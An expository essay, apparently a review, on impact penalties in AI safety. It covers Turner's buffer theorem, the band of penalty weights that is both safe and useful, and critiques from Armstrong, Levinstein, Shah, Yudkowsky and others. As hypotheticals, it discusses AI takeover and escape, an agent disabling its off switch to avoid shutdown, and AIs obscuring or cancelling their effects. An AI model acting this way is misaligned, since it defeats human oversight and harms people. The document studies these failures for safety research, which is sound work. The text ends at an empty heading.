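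The lower edge of the band comes from comparing catastrophes with inaction. A catastrophe scores at most 1 and has an impact of at least I_cat, so its penalized value is at most 1 − λI_cat. Inaction is worth at least 0. No catastrophe can be the best plan when

λ > 1 / I_cat

For the upper edge, take a satisfactory plan with the score u_hi. Its penalized value is at least u_hi − λI_sat. Any plan that scores below u_lo is worth less than u_lo, since a penalty can only reduce its value. The satisfactory plan therefore beats every unsatisfactory low scorer when

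λ < (u_hi − u_lo) / I_sat

Between these two weights, the agent's best plan scores at least u_lo and is not a catastrophe. The buffer α measures how wide the range is, and the theorem guarantees a buffer of α if the upper edge is at least 1 + α times the lower edge:

(I_cat / I_sat) × (u_hi − u_lo) ≥ 1 + α

This is the simple criterion. Its first factor is a cautious estimate of the catastrophe gap, and its second is the spread of satisfactory scores. The proof pairs the lowest impact of any catastrophe with the highest score of any plan, so it does not depend on which catastrophes score highest.

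A refined criterion compares catastrophes with a satisfactory plan instead of with inaction. Such a plan scores at least u_lo and has an impact of at most I_sat, so by the switching rule no catastrophe can overtake it when

λ > (1 − u_lo) / (I_cat − I_sat)

The upper edge stays the same, and dividing it by the new lower edge gives

((I_cat − I_sat) / I_sat) × ((u_hi − u_lo) / (1 − u_lo)) ≥ 1 + α

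The refined criterion is usually easier to satisfy than the simple one, but only if the gap in impact exceeds 1 / u_lo, though TurnTrout writes that it is always easier. With a tenfold gap and a lowest satisfactory score (u_lo) of 0.05, the refined lower edge is about 0.106 times 1 / I_sat and the simple one is 0.1 times 1 / I_sat. Both criteria are valid, so designers can use whichever gives the lower edge.

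### The worked numbers

In TurnTrout's example, catastrophes have at least ten times the impact of satisfactory plans, and satisfactory scores range from 0.4 to 0.7. If we choose the unit of impact so that I_sat is 1, then I_cat is 10 and the upper edge of the band is 0.3.

By the simple criterion, the lower edge is 1 / 10. The ratio of the edges is 10 × 0.3 = 3, so 1 + α = 3 and α = 2, as TurnTrout says. By the refined criterion, the lower edge is 0.6 / 9, or about 0.067. The ratio is 9 × (0.3 / 0.6) = 4.5, so 1 + α = 4.5 and α = 3.5. TurnTrout's post mistakenly gives the refined result as "4.5-buffering", although it defines the buffer by 1 + α and uses that definition for the simple result in the same paragraph.

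An exercise in the post confirms this reading. The task is to find the gap that gives a buffer of 2.6 by the refined criterion when satisfactory scores run from 0.5 to 0.7, and the printed answer is a ratio of at least 10. With a ratio of 10, the formula gives 9 × (0.2 / 0.5) = 3.6, which is 1 + 2.6.

The same four numbers allow a better criterion than the refined one. The upper edge already relies on a plan that scores 0.7, so catastrophes must also beat that plan, which is possible only at weights below (1 − 0.7) / 9, or about 0.033.

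| Catastrophe compared with | Lower edge | Upper edge | Ratio | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction (simple criterion) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 2 |
| A plan scoring at least 0.4 (refined criterion) | 0.067 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| The plan scoring 0.7 | 0.033 | 0.3 | 9 | 8 |

All three rows describe the same agent. The plans do not change, and only the amount of slack in the proof differs.

Even the sharper versions can badly underestimate a band. If we count the painting robot's two clean painting plans as satisfactory, satisfactory scores run from 0.5 to 0.7, I_sat is 2 and I_cat is 10. The simple criterion gives a ratio of 5 × 0.2 = 1, which guarantees no buffer, and the refined one gives 4 × (0.2 / 0.5) = 1.6. Yet the robot paints cars without causing a catastrophe at every weight from 0.0375 to 0.5, a range of more than thirteen to one. A safe band may therefore exist even when the four numbers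 fail the test.

TurnTrout also says that the four numbers let designers choose a reasonable weight on the first try. To do so, they need the value of I_sat, because the gap alone gives only the band's relative width. If a different impact measure doubled every impact, both edges of the band would halve and their ratio would stay the same. A wide buffer therefore does not guarantee that any particular weight, such as 1, is safe. How designers could learn the four numbers before running the agent is a separate problem.

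### What the theorem assumes

In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri compared three methods for limiting side effects and found that only AUP came with guarantees about how to choose the permitted degree of impact. They called this a very promising direction, but noted that the guarantees hold "given certain requirements". But the guarantees hold for any impact measure that meets the theorem's conditions, and the theorem gives no reason to think that AUP meets them.

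Theorem 11 assumes finitely many plans, an agent that finds the exact best one, an accurate impact measure, bounded scores, and correct labels for catastrophes. It also requires a satisfactory plan that reaches the score u_hi. TurnTrout requires only at least one satisfactory plan, which is too weak. Suppose satisfactory scores run from 0.4 to 0.7, but the only satisfactory plan scores 0.5 and has an impact of 1. At a penalty weight of 0.2, its score after the penalty is 0.3, so the agent would prefer a zero-impact plan that scores 0.39.

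The limit to finitely many plans matters least. It ensures that a best plan exists. There might be none if, for example, plans had scores of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, all with the same impact. The limit also ensures that a high enough weight stops the agent. If the agent could instead choose any amount of impact, and its score were the square root of that amount, up to a limit of 1, very small impacts would earn so much score per unit of impact that no weight would make inaction best. The edges of the safe band would still hold, because their proofs compare catastrophes and low-scoring plans with one rival at a time. Fornasier and colleagues prove their result about the order of plans without assuming that the set is finite or even that a best option exists. Klemenc and Scagliotti show that, for all but at most countably many weights, plans whose penalized value approaches the best achievable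 value all approach the same score and the same impact.

A more serious difficulty is that real agents rarely find the exact best plan. Near the edges of the band, the useful plan is only slightly better than its rivals. In the three-plan example with scores of 0.5 and 1 and impacts of 1 and 10, the safe band runs from about 0.056 to 0.5. At a weight of 0.06, the useful plan scores 0.44 after the penalty and the catastrophe scores 0.40. An agent that accepts any plan within 0.1 of the best might choose either. To be sure of the useful plan, designers would have to keep the weight between about 0.067 and 0.4, which cuts the ratio of the upper edge to the lower from nine to six. If the agent accepted plans that were worse than the best by 0.4 or more, no weight would be reliably safe. And if Turner's later view of reward is right, a trained system may not be trying to maximize the penalized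 score at all, and the theorem would then not apply to it.

Even a correct calculation can yield a safe band that doesn't exist if the impact measure is wrong. Lindner and colleagues describe this problem in chaotic environments, where ordinary movements can change the weather. A measure that cannot separate chaotic changes from harm will penalize every action heavily. The agent then does nothing at most weights, and at the low weights where it does act, the penalty is too weak to prevent side effects. Suppose chaos adds 20 units of measured impact to both active plans in the three-plan example. The impacts become 21 and 30, so the ratio between them falls from 10 to about 1.4. The catastrophic plan still scores twice as much as the other active plan, so the ratio condition fails and the band disappears. Lindner and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting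 the detailed consequences of their actions.

AUP has another problem here because its measure depends on values the agent must first learn. Schimpf and Fluri point out that an agent learning them in the real world could cause harm before the penalty works properly, and that what it learns in a training environment may not carry over.

Without bounded scores the band would have no lower edge, because the numerator of that edge is the highest score any catastrophe could have.

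Finally, the labels have to be right, and I_cat has to cover catastrophes that nobody has thought of. In the example with a tenfold gap, the simple criterion gives a band from 0.1 to 0.3. Suppose that the best satisfactory plan scores 0.7 with an impact of 1, and that the designers have overlooked a catastrophe that scores 1 with an impact of 2. The catastrophe beats the satisfactory plan at every weight below 0.3, so the agent would choose it, or something that scores even better after the penalty, throughout the supposedly safe band. Labels can also be too broad. If designers count minor accidents as catastrophes, I_cat falls and the theorem may no longer guarantee any band, even if some weights would prevent everything the designers need to exclude.

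The theorem excludes catastrophes and low scores, but the best plan inside the band may still score above u_hi and do real damage short of catastrophe. If the painting robot had a plan that scored 0.9 with an impact of 2 and ruined a neighbor's garden, it would choose that plan over the sprayer at every weight.

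## The case that no penalty weight is both safe and useful

The safe band is empty under the ratio condition if the catastrophe scores at least ten times as much as the useful plan, even when its impact is ten times as large. The band can also be empty if useful work changes the world about as much as a catastrophe would. Designers have a lot of control over the scores because they write the scoring rule, but they have much less control over how much the world changes when an AI cures a disease.

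### Catastrophes that score too well

Suppose an agent has three plans, and the useful one achieves very little of what the task score counts:

| Plan | Task score u | Impact I |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 | 0 |
| Useful plan | 0.05 | 1 |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 10 |

The catastrophe has ten times the useful plan's impact but twenty times its score, so the ratio condition fails. After the penalty, the plans are worth:

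| Weight λ | Inaction | Useful plan | Catastrophe | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.10 | Inaction |
| 0.09 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.10 | Catastrophe |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.60 | Catastrophe |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.90 | Catastrophe |

Inaction scores highest at penalty weights above 0.1, and the catastrophe scores highest at all lower weights. The useful plan scores higher than inaction only at weights below 0.05, where the catastrophe scores more than 0.5. The useful plan would score highest at some weights only if the catastrophe had more than 20 times its impact. Even at 25 times, this safe band would run from about 0.04 to 0.05.

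A designer can easily write a lopsided score like this by accident. Any goal that counts objects without limit, such as making paperclips, produces one.

Donald Hobson gave an extreme version of this argument in a comment on Turner's post about the buffer theorem. He imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility, or task score, of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He wrote that it would probably involve taking over the universe and that he did not want the agent to carry it out. At a penalty weight of 10⁹⁰⁰, the penalty on this plan is 10⁹⁵⁰, which is negligible compared with 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Inaction scores better than this plan only at weights above 10⁹⁵⁰, where a useful plan with an impact of 1 would need a score above 10⁹⁵⁰ to be worth doing. Hobson thought a hard limit on impact would be better than a penalty.

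Turner replied that utility in his framework lies between 0 and 1, and that designers are fine if the theorem's conditions hold. If no plan can score more than 1, a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ is worse than doing nothing at any penalty weight above 10⁻⁵⁰.

### Bounded scores and easy targets

Bounding the scores does not by itself guarantee a safe band. Dividing every score in Hobson's example by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would put them all between 0 and 1. His plan would then score 1, and a useful plan that used to score 1 would score 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The safe band depends on the ratio between these two scores, which would not change. Turner's reply still holds, but only because his theorem also requires a reasonable spread of satisfactory scores, which the rescaled scores lack.

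This is why Armstrong and Levinstein also want scores near the limit to be fairly easy to reach. One way to arrange that is to stop counting at some point. Suppose a well-run factory makes 900,000 paperclips and a takeover makes 900 billion:

| Scoring rule | Factory's score | Takeover's score | Gap in impact needed for a safe band |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per paperclip | 900,000 | 900 billion | More than 1,000,000 |
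| Share of the largest possible number | 0.000001 | 1 | More than 1,000,000 |
| Share of a target of one million, with no credit beyond it | 0.9 | 1 | More than 1.11 |

The second and third rules are both bounded, but only the third makes a high score easy to reach.

An agent with an easy target may still go to extremes to be sure of hitting it. In *Low impact*, a page on the reference site Arbital, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep overfilling a cauldron, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full. An impact penalty handles this case well. Suppose one broomstick fills the cauldron with a probability of 99% and an impact of 1, while a legion raises the probability to 99.99% and adds 100 units of impact. The legion adds only 0.0099 to the probability, so at any weight above about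 0.0001 its added penalty exceeds that gain. The single broomstick is still worth using at any weight below 0.99.

The remedy works for jobs with a natural stopping point that an ordinary plan can nearly reach, such as filling a cauldron or painting a particular car. It does not work for ending all cancer, because a useful plan might achieve one percent of that goal, and a catastrophic plan that achieved all of it would score a hundred times as much. Designers can always make the target easier by asking for less, but they then get a smaller result. The argument from scores is therefore a good reason not to give an agent open-ended goals, but a weak reason to think that no goal has a safe band.

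### Useful plans that no weight selects

Giving the agent additional useful plans does not always help. Suppose it can also choose a plan with an impact of 3 and a score of 0.25, or one with an impact of 6 and a score of 0.55. Both are far better than the original useful plan and have much less impact than the catastrophe. The agent still does not choose any of the three useful plans at any penalty weight.

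Each plan can be drawn as a point on a graph, with impact on the horizontal axis and task score on the vertical axis. The penalty weight is the slope of a straight line, and the agent picks the last plan this line touches as it moves upward without tilting. Inaction is at the bottom left and the catastrophe is at the top right. A second straight line, drawn between them, passes through scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at impacts of 1, 3 and 6, and the three useful plans all lie just below it. The last plan the moving line touches is therefore either inaction or the catastrophe, whatever the penalty weight.

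In multi-objective optimization, the study of choices that involve several competing goals, all three useful plans here are called "unsupported". An appendix to *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper about a chat interface for such choices, calls a nondominated option "unsupported" if no set of weights selects it and "supported" if some set does.

The three decent plans that the agent ignores lose even to a gamble between the catastrophe and inaction. A 10% chance of the catastrophe and a 90% chance of inaction has an average score of 0.1 and an average impact of 1. If the agent judges gambles by their averages, this one beats the useful plan that scores 0.05 with the same impact. A designer would never accept that trade, but the formula allows it because a high enough score can outweigh the penalty for a catastrophe.

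The same thing can happen with a continuous range of plans. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove it with a small example from machine learning, which translates easily into scores and impacts. Let the agent choose any angle x from 0 to 90 degrees, with

u = 1 − cos x and I = sin x

At 0 degrees the impact and the score are both 0, and at 90 degrees both are 1. At 30 degrees the impact is 0.5 and the score is about 0.13. The agent chooses 90 degrees at any weight below 1 and 0 degrees at any weight above 1. At a weight of exactly 1 it is indifferent between the two. It never chooses an angle in between at any weight.

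This happens because each further unit of impact adds more to the score than the last. Power could plausibly work like that, since an agent with one factory can use it to build a second. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, warns that weighted sums tend to select extreme options, which makes them problematic when nobody knows the shape of the trade-off in advance. For an impact penalty, the extremes are inaction and catastrophe. Ramirez and his coauthors add that checking the shape near a desired limit would require first solving the problem with that limit.

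Turner's result that "deals get worse over time" applies only to plans that the agent chooses at some weight. It does not rule out increasing returns, because the agent skips the plans that would break the pattern.

A hard cap on impact avoids the problem. With a cap of 5, the agent in the example takes the plan that scores 0.25, and Ramirez and colleagues note that a cap can reach every nondominated trade-off, including those that a weighted sum misses. They recommend penalties for preferences and hard constraints for non-negotiable requirements. Excluding catastrophes is such a requirement, so Hobson had a good point. However, training with constraints can be unstable, and a system that meets a requirement in training may violate it later. A cap also doesn't help if the useful plan has as much impact as the catastrophe.

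### Whether an AI can act without a large impact

Armstrong and Levinstein thought that there might often be no penalty weight that is both safe and useful, and they called this the "central failure" of adjusting the weight. Once people know that an AI has done something, they may report it, pass the news on and comment on it. The news could affect the future development of AI, economic policy or even philosophy. If the AI can predict such effects, they count toward the impact of anything it does. It must then either do nothing or have a large impact, so no weight is suitable.

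Publicity would shrink the catastrophe gap as the chaotic effects that Lindner and colleagues describe do, by adding the same amount of impact to every active plan. If the useful plan scores 0.5 with an impact of 1 and the catastrophe scores 1 with an impact of 10, the band disappears once publicity adds 8 units to both. If the useful plan scored 0.9, the band would not disappear until publicity added 80. An easy target therefore helps here too, although designers would still have to use a much lower weight if the added impact were large.

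The problem is worse if the impact measure has a maximum. Armstrong and Levinstein's simplest measure is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. If every noticeable action came close to that maximum, all active plans would receive about the same penalty. The agent would then either do nothing or carry out the plan with the highest score.

Armstrong and Levinstein offer some partial remedies. One is to keep the AI in a sealed environment, so that people cannot tell whether it is running and only its decisions can have visible effects. Another is to count only effects that the AI can predict. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who chooses a candidate partly because the breakfast included apricots and so decides a close election. Armstrong and Levinstein think this large effect should count as low impact because the AI could not have foreseen it. These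 remedies don't cover the useful result itself, which people usually have to notice in order to benefit from it. A more capable AI could also predict more of the consequences of its actions, so the second remedy would exclude fewer of them.

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, went further in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a discussion that Turner started in 2019. Filan argued that any computer that does something important will change the course of the world. People wait for a program to finish or drive through traffic that it has redirected, and so they meet different people and have different children. To ignore such changes, an impact measure would need to be based on a description of the world much like the one people use when they judge how good it is. Filan suspected that designers who could build such a measure could teach the AI human values instead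 of using an impact penalty. He called this more of an impression than a belief.

Publicity affects AUP less than it affects a penalty based on a long list of world features, because AUP measures only the agent's own abilities. Appearing in the local news hardly makes a painting robot more powerful. But Rohin Shah pointed out that almost any action might make people slightly more likely to switch the agent off. This would change what the agent could achieve later, so AUP would penalize the action. If the designers had set the penalty's strength based on a harmless action that people were used to, the agent might be unable to do anything else.

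### Shah's three requirements

Shah has made a broader claim, which covers every possible impact measure. He thinks it is hard for a measure to meet three requirements at once:

- objectivity, meaning that it does not depend on human values
- safety, meaning that it prevents every catastrophic plan
- usefulness, meaning that the AI can still do useful things

He thinks researchers working on impact measures clearly aim for objectivity and safety but usually say little about usefulness. He expects a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two.

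Two of the requirements are easy to meet. Shah's example is a penalty of 1.01 for every action except inaction. It makes no reference to human values and prevents every catastrophe, but since no plan can score more than 1, the agent never does anything. Shah noted that this penalty met all of Turner's proposed conditions for a good impact measure except one, that the measure be a "natural kind", meaning a concept with real unity. Shah thought that condition was a matter of opinion.

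His more realistic example is designing a robot to care for elderly people. He doubted that an AUP agent could do this today in a low-impact way. If it could, he expected that the same agent would carry out a catastrophic plan for some other goal. One reason was that people might learn from the robot's design how to build a dangerous AI, so the design could have a large impact even if the robot was harmless. A penalty weight low enough to permit the design might therefore also permit a catastrophe.

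He also considered von Neumann probes, spacecraft that travel to other star systems and build copies of themselves. If people wanted such probes but could not build them without an AI's help, an AUP agent could not build them either, even if it knew what people wanted. It also could not stop an asteroid that was about to wipe out humanity.

Turner warned against believing impossibility claims like Shah's without a proof. He thought researchers had struggled with impact measures partly because they had wrongly believed similar claims. A claim about all possible measures is very strong, and it is often hard to tell whether something is impossible or whether nobody has yet seen how to do it. Turner added that critics had found particular methods that AUP ruled out, but no goal that it made unachievable. He thought people could get their probes too, but he had not yet published his reasoning.

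Shah agreed that he had not proved his claim and restated it as a test: anyone who proposes an impact measure should explain why the argument does not apply to it. The test seems fair. Turner is right that nobody has shown the safe band to be empty for every measure, but anyone who relies on a safe band needs a reason to think it exists, and the lack of an impossibility proof is not one.

Objectivity is probably the easiest of the three to give up. Victoria Krakovna wrote in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* that she did not think it was very important in itself, as long as designing an impact measure is easier than teaching an AI everything people value. She mentioned a method that infers what people have taken care to preserve by examining the state of the world when the AI starts, with no further human input. Turner expected AUP agents to learn a little about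 human values anyway, because they would avoid actions that made people more likely to switch them off. Shah welcomed this but thought it supported his claim, since a measure that worked this way would not be objective.

### Useful tasks that are drastic

Even an impact measure that took some account of human values would work poorly for tasks whose purpose is to change the world. Yudkowsky is especially concerned with what he calls a pivotal act, such as using an AI in a plan that makes it much less likely that some other AI will turn the Earth into paperclips. If the plan works, it affects many galaxies that would otherwise have become paperclips too. An agent with an impact penalty might refuse to carry out the plan, carry it out in a way that is unlikely to succeed, or carry it out and then act to restore the original level of danger.

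With a task like this, there may be almost no gap in impact between the useful plan and a catastrophe, so neither a penalty nor a hard cap could reliably separate them. In a comment on *Low impact*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would be a lot less worried if there were a simple, easily trained concept that covered everything an AI shouldn't do and still allowed pivotal acts.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion without assuming a single decisive act. He wanted AI to help people negotiate, enforce agreements, improve institutions and build better AI while the world is changing very fast. He wasn't sure that the terrible outcomes in such a world would involve more objective impact than the intended ones. He expected things to go wrong over months or years as people lost track of events, and thought it less likely that an AI meant to have a small impact would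 suddenly have a large one. He thought low impact would be the right aim if everyone had agreed not to transform the world with AI and worried only about doing so by accident, but he considered that situation quite unlikely.

Such an agent may not be a good choice for ordinary tasks either. Another participant in the same discussion observed that AUP is meant to prevent catastrophic side effects but not smaller ones. If AUP were an AI's only safeguard, using the AI to invent a better gadget or advance somebody's career would therefore not be worth the smaller harms. People would have to reserve it for reducing the risk of a global catastrophe. If Yudkowsky is right, that is the kind of work an impact penalty is most likely to prevent.

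A task can be very difficult without being drastic. Naiff and Goel open their review with Yudkowsky's problem of getting an AI to place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Nobody has the technology to do this, so an AI that managed it would be extremely capable, yet the result would be only two strawberries on a plate. The catastrophe gap argument is strongest for tasks like this. It is less clear that the AI could get the technology without a drastic impact, since a machine that can copy living cells would have many other uses.

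Turner has accepted much of the criticism. In a comment on *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, he wrote that a low-impact AI's inability to do really ambitious things "seems like a true critique", at least for now. He added that the critique had little to do with his main reasons for working on the subject, which included understanding why agents seek power. He had earlier told a critic that he hoped to use AUP for technical oracles, meaning question-answering systems that could help researchers solve particular problems in AI safety. The oracle could stay weak while people did the ambitious work. Its answers might still change the world, so the designers would have to decide whether the consequences of an answer count as the oracle's impact.

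### Exempting the effects people want

Armstrong and Levinstein would exempt the intended good effect from the penalty. People cannot list every bad effect in advance, but they often know quite precisely which good effect they want. Without an exemption, an agent might even try to cancel the benefit. Yudkowsky describes an AI that paints cars pink and then obscures people's vision so that they won't notice, and one that cures cancer and then kills enough people to bring the death rate back to its previous level.

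An exemption widens the catastrophe gap by lowering the measured impact of useful plans, but it can also lower the measured impact of some catastrophes. Suppose a cure has an impact of 100, the agent's escape has an impact of 1,000, and the designers exempt everything that follows from the cure. The cure's impact might drop to 1 while the escape's stays at 1,000. But the impact of a "cure" that spreads and destroys the biosphere would also drop to 1. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Low impact* with the example of pink paint made of self-replicating nanomachines. To exempt only the acceptable consequences, the agent would have to know which ones people find acceptable, and impact measures were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. He allows that a short list of exempt effects might be enough for an AI with limited tasks.

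Armstrong and Levinstein propose three more specific exemptions. The simplest applies to an AI whose job is to send a message, O. The designers add a backup system that sends a random message if the AI never starts, so that any message could appear without the AI. Impact is then

I = max over V of | P(V given that the AI ran and O appeared) − P(V given that the AI never ran and O appeared) |

where V is a combination of values for the world features. The consequences of reading O are the same in both cases, so they cancel out. The AI still receives a penalty for escaping or gathering resources, because those would be additional differences. But this exemption does nothing to make the message safe. If O were the blueprint for a devastating weapon that people then built, the damage would occur in both cases and the AI would receive no penalty for it.

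The next proposal makes the exemption depend on success. The AI recommends one of a thousand stocks. If it never starts, something else picks a stock at random. The designers later announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others, and the penalty compares only worlds in which they announced a success. A world in which the AI picked the winner must therefore resemble a world in which a random choice happened to be right. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it can still raise the chance of success from one in a thousand to something much higher.

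This is safer than exempting any message, but it greatly limits what the AI can do. A lucky guess among a thousand stocks is not strange, so a world resembling one where it happened is probably safe. But nobody would find a cure for cancer in a random message, and a world where somebody had would be so strange that resembling it would guarantee little. The AI can also give only a little help, because a choice among a thousand options carries about ten bits of information, far less than a detailed technical design. And the announcement must never become the AI's goal, because the AI could then get the designers to announce a success in other ways.

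The third proposal is for a drastic task, aiming a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for the Earth. A low-impact AI would refuse to help, since saving the Earth is a very large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore use two AIs, Alice and Bob, and start each with a signal that has a small chance of failing. Alice works out the laser's horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob never started, though she knows he almost certainly did. In those worlds the laser misses, so her coordinate has a low impact and she is willing to provide it. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. People combine the two coordinates and deflect the asteroid.

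The design has to keep Alice and Bob apart. If they were robots that could see each other, each would watch the other move while having to act as if it were switched off, and nobody could predict what they would do. The job must also divide into parts that achieve nothing separately, as coordinates do but most work does not.

The greatest safety weakness is that Alice's penalty applies only if Bob is off, when he is actually on. Armstrong and Levinstein think that she can do little damage by outputting just a coordinate. They also considered giving the AIs more freedom. Each would learn a general concept of low impact from the worlds in which the other is off, then apply it everywhere. But one concept that fits those worlds perfectly is "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on". People can see at once that this concept is artificial, but they knew of no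 easy way to make an AI reject it.

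## The case that the safe band is narrow or moves

Even if a safe band exists, designers may step over it. Armstrong and Levinstein draw the penalty weight as a dial, in two versions. The first, which may match how people intuitively picture it, has a wide safe zone between the settings where the AI does nothing and those where it is dangerous. The second has almost no safe zone, so designers could take a million steps through the settings where the AI does nothing and then move straight into danger on the next step.

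Naiff and Goel repeat this worry and add that the safe band may be unstable, so a weight that is safe today might not be safe later. Designers can mostly avoid the sudden jump by dividing the weight instead of subtracting from it, but a band that moves is a harder problem.

### Subtracting from the weight or dividing it

In the original three-plan example, the useful plan scores 0.5 with an impact of 1 and the catastrophe scores 1 with an impact of 10, so the safe band runs from about 0.056 to 0.5. If the designers start at a weight of 1,000 and subtract 1 each time, the agent does nothing at every whole number down to 1. The thousandth step takes the weight from 1 to 0, past the whole safe band, and the agent carries out the catastrophe.

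If the designers halve the weight at each step, the eleventh step brings it to 0.488 and the agent does the useful job. It would still do the job at 0.244, 0.122 and 0.061. Only the fifteenth halving, to 0.031, would lead to the catastrophe.

Smaller subtractions can work too. The band is about 0.444 wide, so subtracting 0.4 each time will land in it, although it takes 2,499 steps. But how small the subtractions must be depends on the unit of impact. If the measure gave every plan a thousand times as much impact, the band would run from 0.000056 to 0.0005, and subtracting 0.4 would jump over it. Halving would still reach it, in 21 steps instead of eleven.

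Division works because it depends only on the band's relative width. Call the lower edge L and the buffer α, so that the upper edge is at least (1 + α)L. A weight that is still too high is at or above the upper edge. Dividing it by k leaves at least (1 + α)L / k, which is above L whenever

k < 1 + α

Lowering the weight cannot skip the band if each step divides it by less than the ratio of the band's upper edge to its lower edge. In the example that ratio is 9, so dividing by anything less than 9 is safe. Dividing by 10 can skip the band, depending on the starting weight. A weight that starts at 1,000 reaches 0.1, which is inside the band, but one that starts at 550 goes from 0.55, above the band, to 0.055, below it, and the agent chooses the catastrophe.

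A narrow band mostly costs time:

| Buffer α | Safe divisor | Steps to lower the weight a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 2 | 20 |
| More than 0.1 | 1.1 | 145 |
| More than 0.01 | 1.01 | 1,389 |
| More than 0.001 | 1.001 | 13,823 |

Even the tests in the last row are feasible if a computer can run them in simulation, but they would take about 265 years if each one required running a real agent for a week. A band that narrow would also help little if the agent sometimes picks a plan slightly worse than the best, because the useful plan would score only slightly higher than the alternatives.

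Armstrong and Levinstein say designers have little idea of the right weight, and therefore of how fast to approach it. But with division, designers don't need to know where the band is, because halving the weight from a high enough start will find any band with a buffer above 1. They do need a reliable minimum for the buffer, so the objection still holds if the buffer is unknown or tiny.

Lowering the weight works in the example because the two weights at which the agent switches, 0.5 and 0.056, are far enough apart. Both switches are abrupt, so the procedure doesn't need the smooth transition from "safe and ineffective" to "harmful and effective" that Naiff and Goel write that it assumes.

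### A safe weight that stops being safe

This argument assumes that the band is fixed. Suppose a more capable version of the agent finds a catastrophe that still scores 1 but has an impact of only 3. The lower edge of the band rises to (1 − 0.5) / (3 − 1) = 0.25. A weight of 0.1 used to be safe, but at that weight the catastrophe is now worth 0.7 and the useful plan only 0.4.

| Catastrophe's impact | Safe band | Best plan at 0.1 | Best plan at 0.45 |
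|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.056 to 0.5 | Useful plan | Useful plan |
| 5 | 0.125 to 0.5 | Catastrophe | Useful plan |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.5 | Catastrophe | Useful plan |
| 2 | None | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

A weight near the top of the band is much more robust than one near the bottom. Designers who lower the weight gradually will end up near the top if they stop as soon as the agent does something useful. Turner recommended stopping there in 2018, but he also agreed with a critic that the scheme invites abuse by greedy people. A lower weight often produces a plan that scores better, and each reduction shrinks the safety margin.

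The band can also move while the designers are looking for it. If the lower edge rises by a factor of g between two steps and the upper edge doesn't move, dividing by k is safe only if k × g is less than 1 + α. In the example, the lower edge rises by a factor of 4.5 and 1 + α is 9, so the designers would have to divide by less than 2.

A more capable agent may also find better harmless plans, which can widen the band. If it finds one that scores 0.9 with an impact of 1, the band runs from 0.05 to 0.9 even when the catastrophe's impact is 3, so a weight of 0.1 is safe again. At that weight, the agent prefers a catastrophe that scores 1 to a useful plan that scores 0.5 with an impact of 1 if the catastrophe's impact is below 6. If the useful plan scores 0.9, the agent prefers the catastrophe only if its impact is below 2. A given weight is therefore less likely to end up outside the band when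 the goal is easy to achieve harmlessly. It is still a matter of luck whether the agent's harmless methods improve as fast as its dangerous ones.

### New abilities and longer horizons

There is reason to expect the measured impact of a takeover to fall as agents improve. AUP counts changes in what the agent could achieve, and a very capable agent could already achieve a great deal, partly because it could take over later. Turner observed in 2020 that even locking a superintelligence in a box barely reduces how well it could achieve its goals. He asked whether its power would ever change much by this measure unless it was switched off. If a takeover raises a weak agent's ability from 0.2 to 0.95 and a strong agent's from 0.9 to 0.95, its measured impact is fifteen times smaller for the strong agent.

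A longer planning horizon can raise the penalty weight needed to prevent a takeover. Agents usually discount later rewards by a fixed factor per step. If a takeover brings a reward of 1 after 100 steps, it is worth about 0.37 now at a factor of 0.99 and about 0.90 at a factor of 0.999. An agent with the lower factor would prefer an immediate reward of 0.5 even without a penalty. An agent with the higher factor would choose the takeover at any weight below about 0.045, if the impacts are still 1 and 10. A weight of 0.01 would therefore be safe for the first agent but too low for the second.

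The measure also has a horizon, so the band can move even when the agent has learned nothing new. Turner's 2018 design added up an agent's impacts over a long period, such as a hundred years, and then started again from zero. One flaw he listed is that the penalty captures less long-term impact as the period nears its end. If a catastrophe has an impact of 1 a year for ten years and the agent starts it three years before the period ends, only 3 units count, and the lower edge is at 0.25 again.

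### New surroundings and revised beliefs

Turner thought an agent with a poor understanding of the world was unlikely to have a large impact by mistake, provided that nobody put it near the means to cause one. The condition matters because designers may tune an agent in one place and use it in another. A painting robot in a garage would have to gain control of a lot of equipment before it could do serious harm, but in a chemical plant it might only have to open a valve. Designers would therefore learn little from tests in the garage about the right penalty weight for the plant.

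Every impact measure also relies on the agent's model of the world, and this model changes as the agent learns. Naiff and Goel worry that a better model could make the agent's idea of low impact drift away from people's. They note that something similar happens to humans. For example, someone who loses their religious faith may come to see private blasphemy as trivial instead of very serious.

They also discuss a problem that Armstrong posed, in which an AI realizes that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably change the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. If this improvement in the AI's predictions adds 1,000 units of impact to both the useful plan and the catastrophe, the band disappears, as it can with publicity, and the penalty stops working.

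However, a change in beliefs does not always move the band. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can disable its off switch to keep collecting its reward. If it thinks there is a 95% chance that somebody will switch it off, disabling the switch has an impact of 0.95 and raises its expected task score by 0.95. If it thinks the chance is 0.1%, both figures are 0.001. The agent therefore leaves the switch alone at any weight above 1, whatever it thinks the chance is. The band moves when a new belief changes the scores and impacts in different proportions, as the discovery about the orbits does.

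### Impacts that add up

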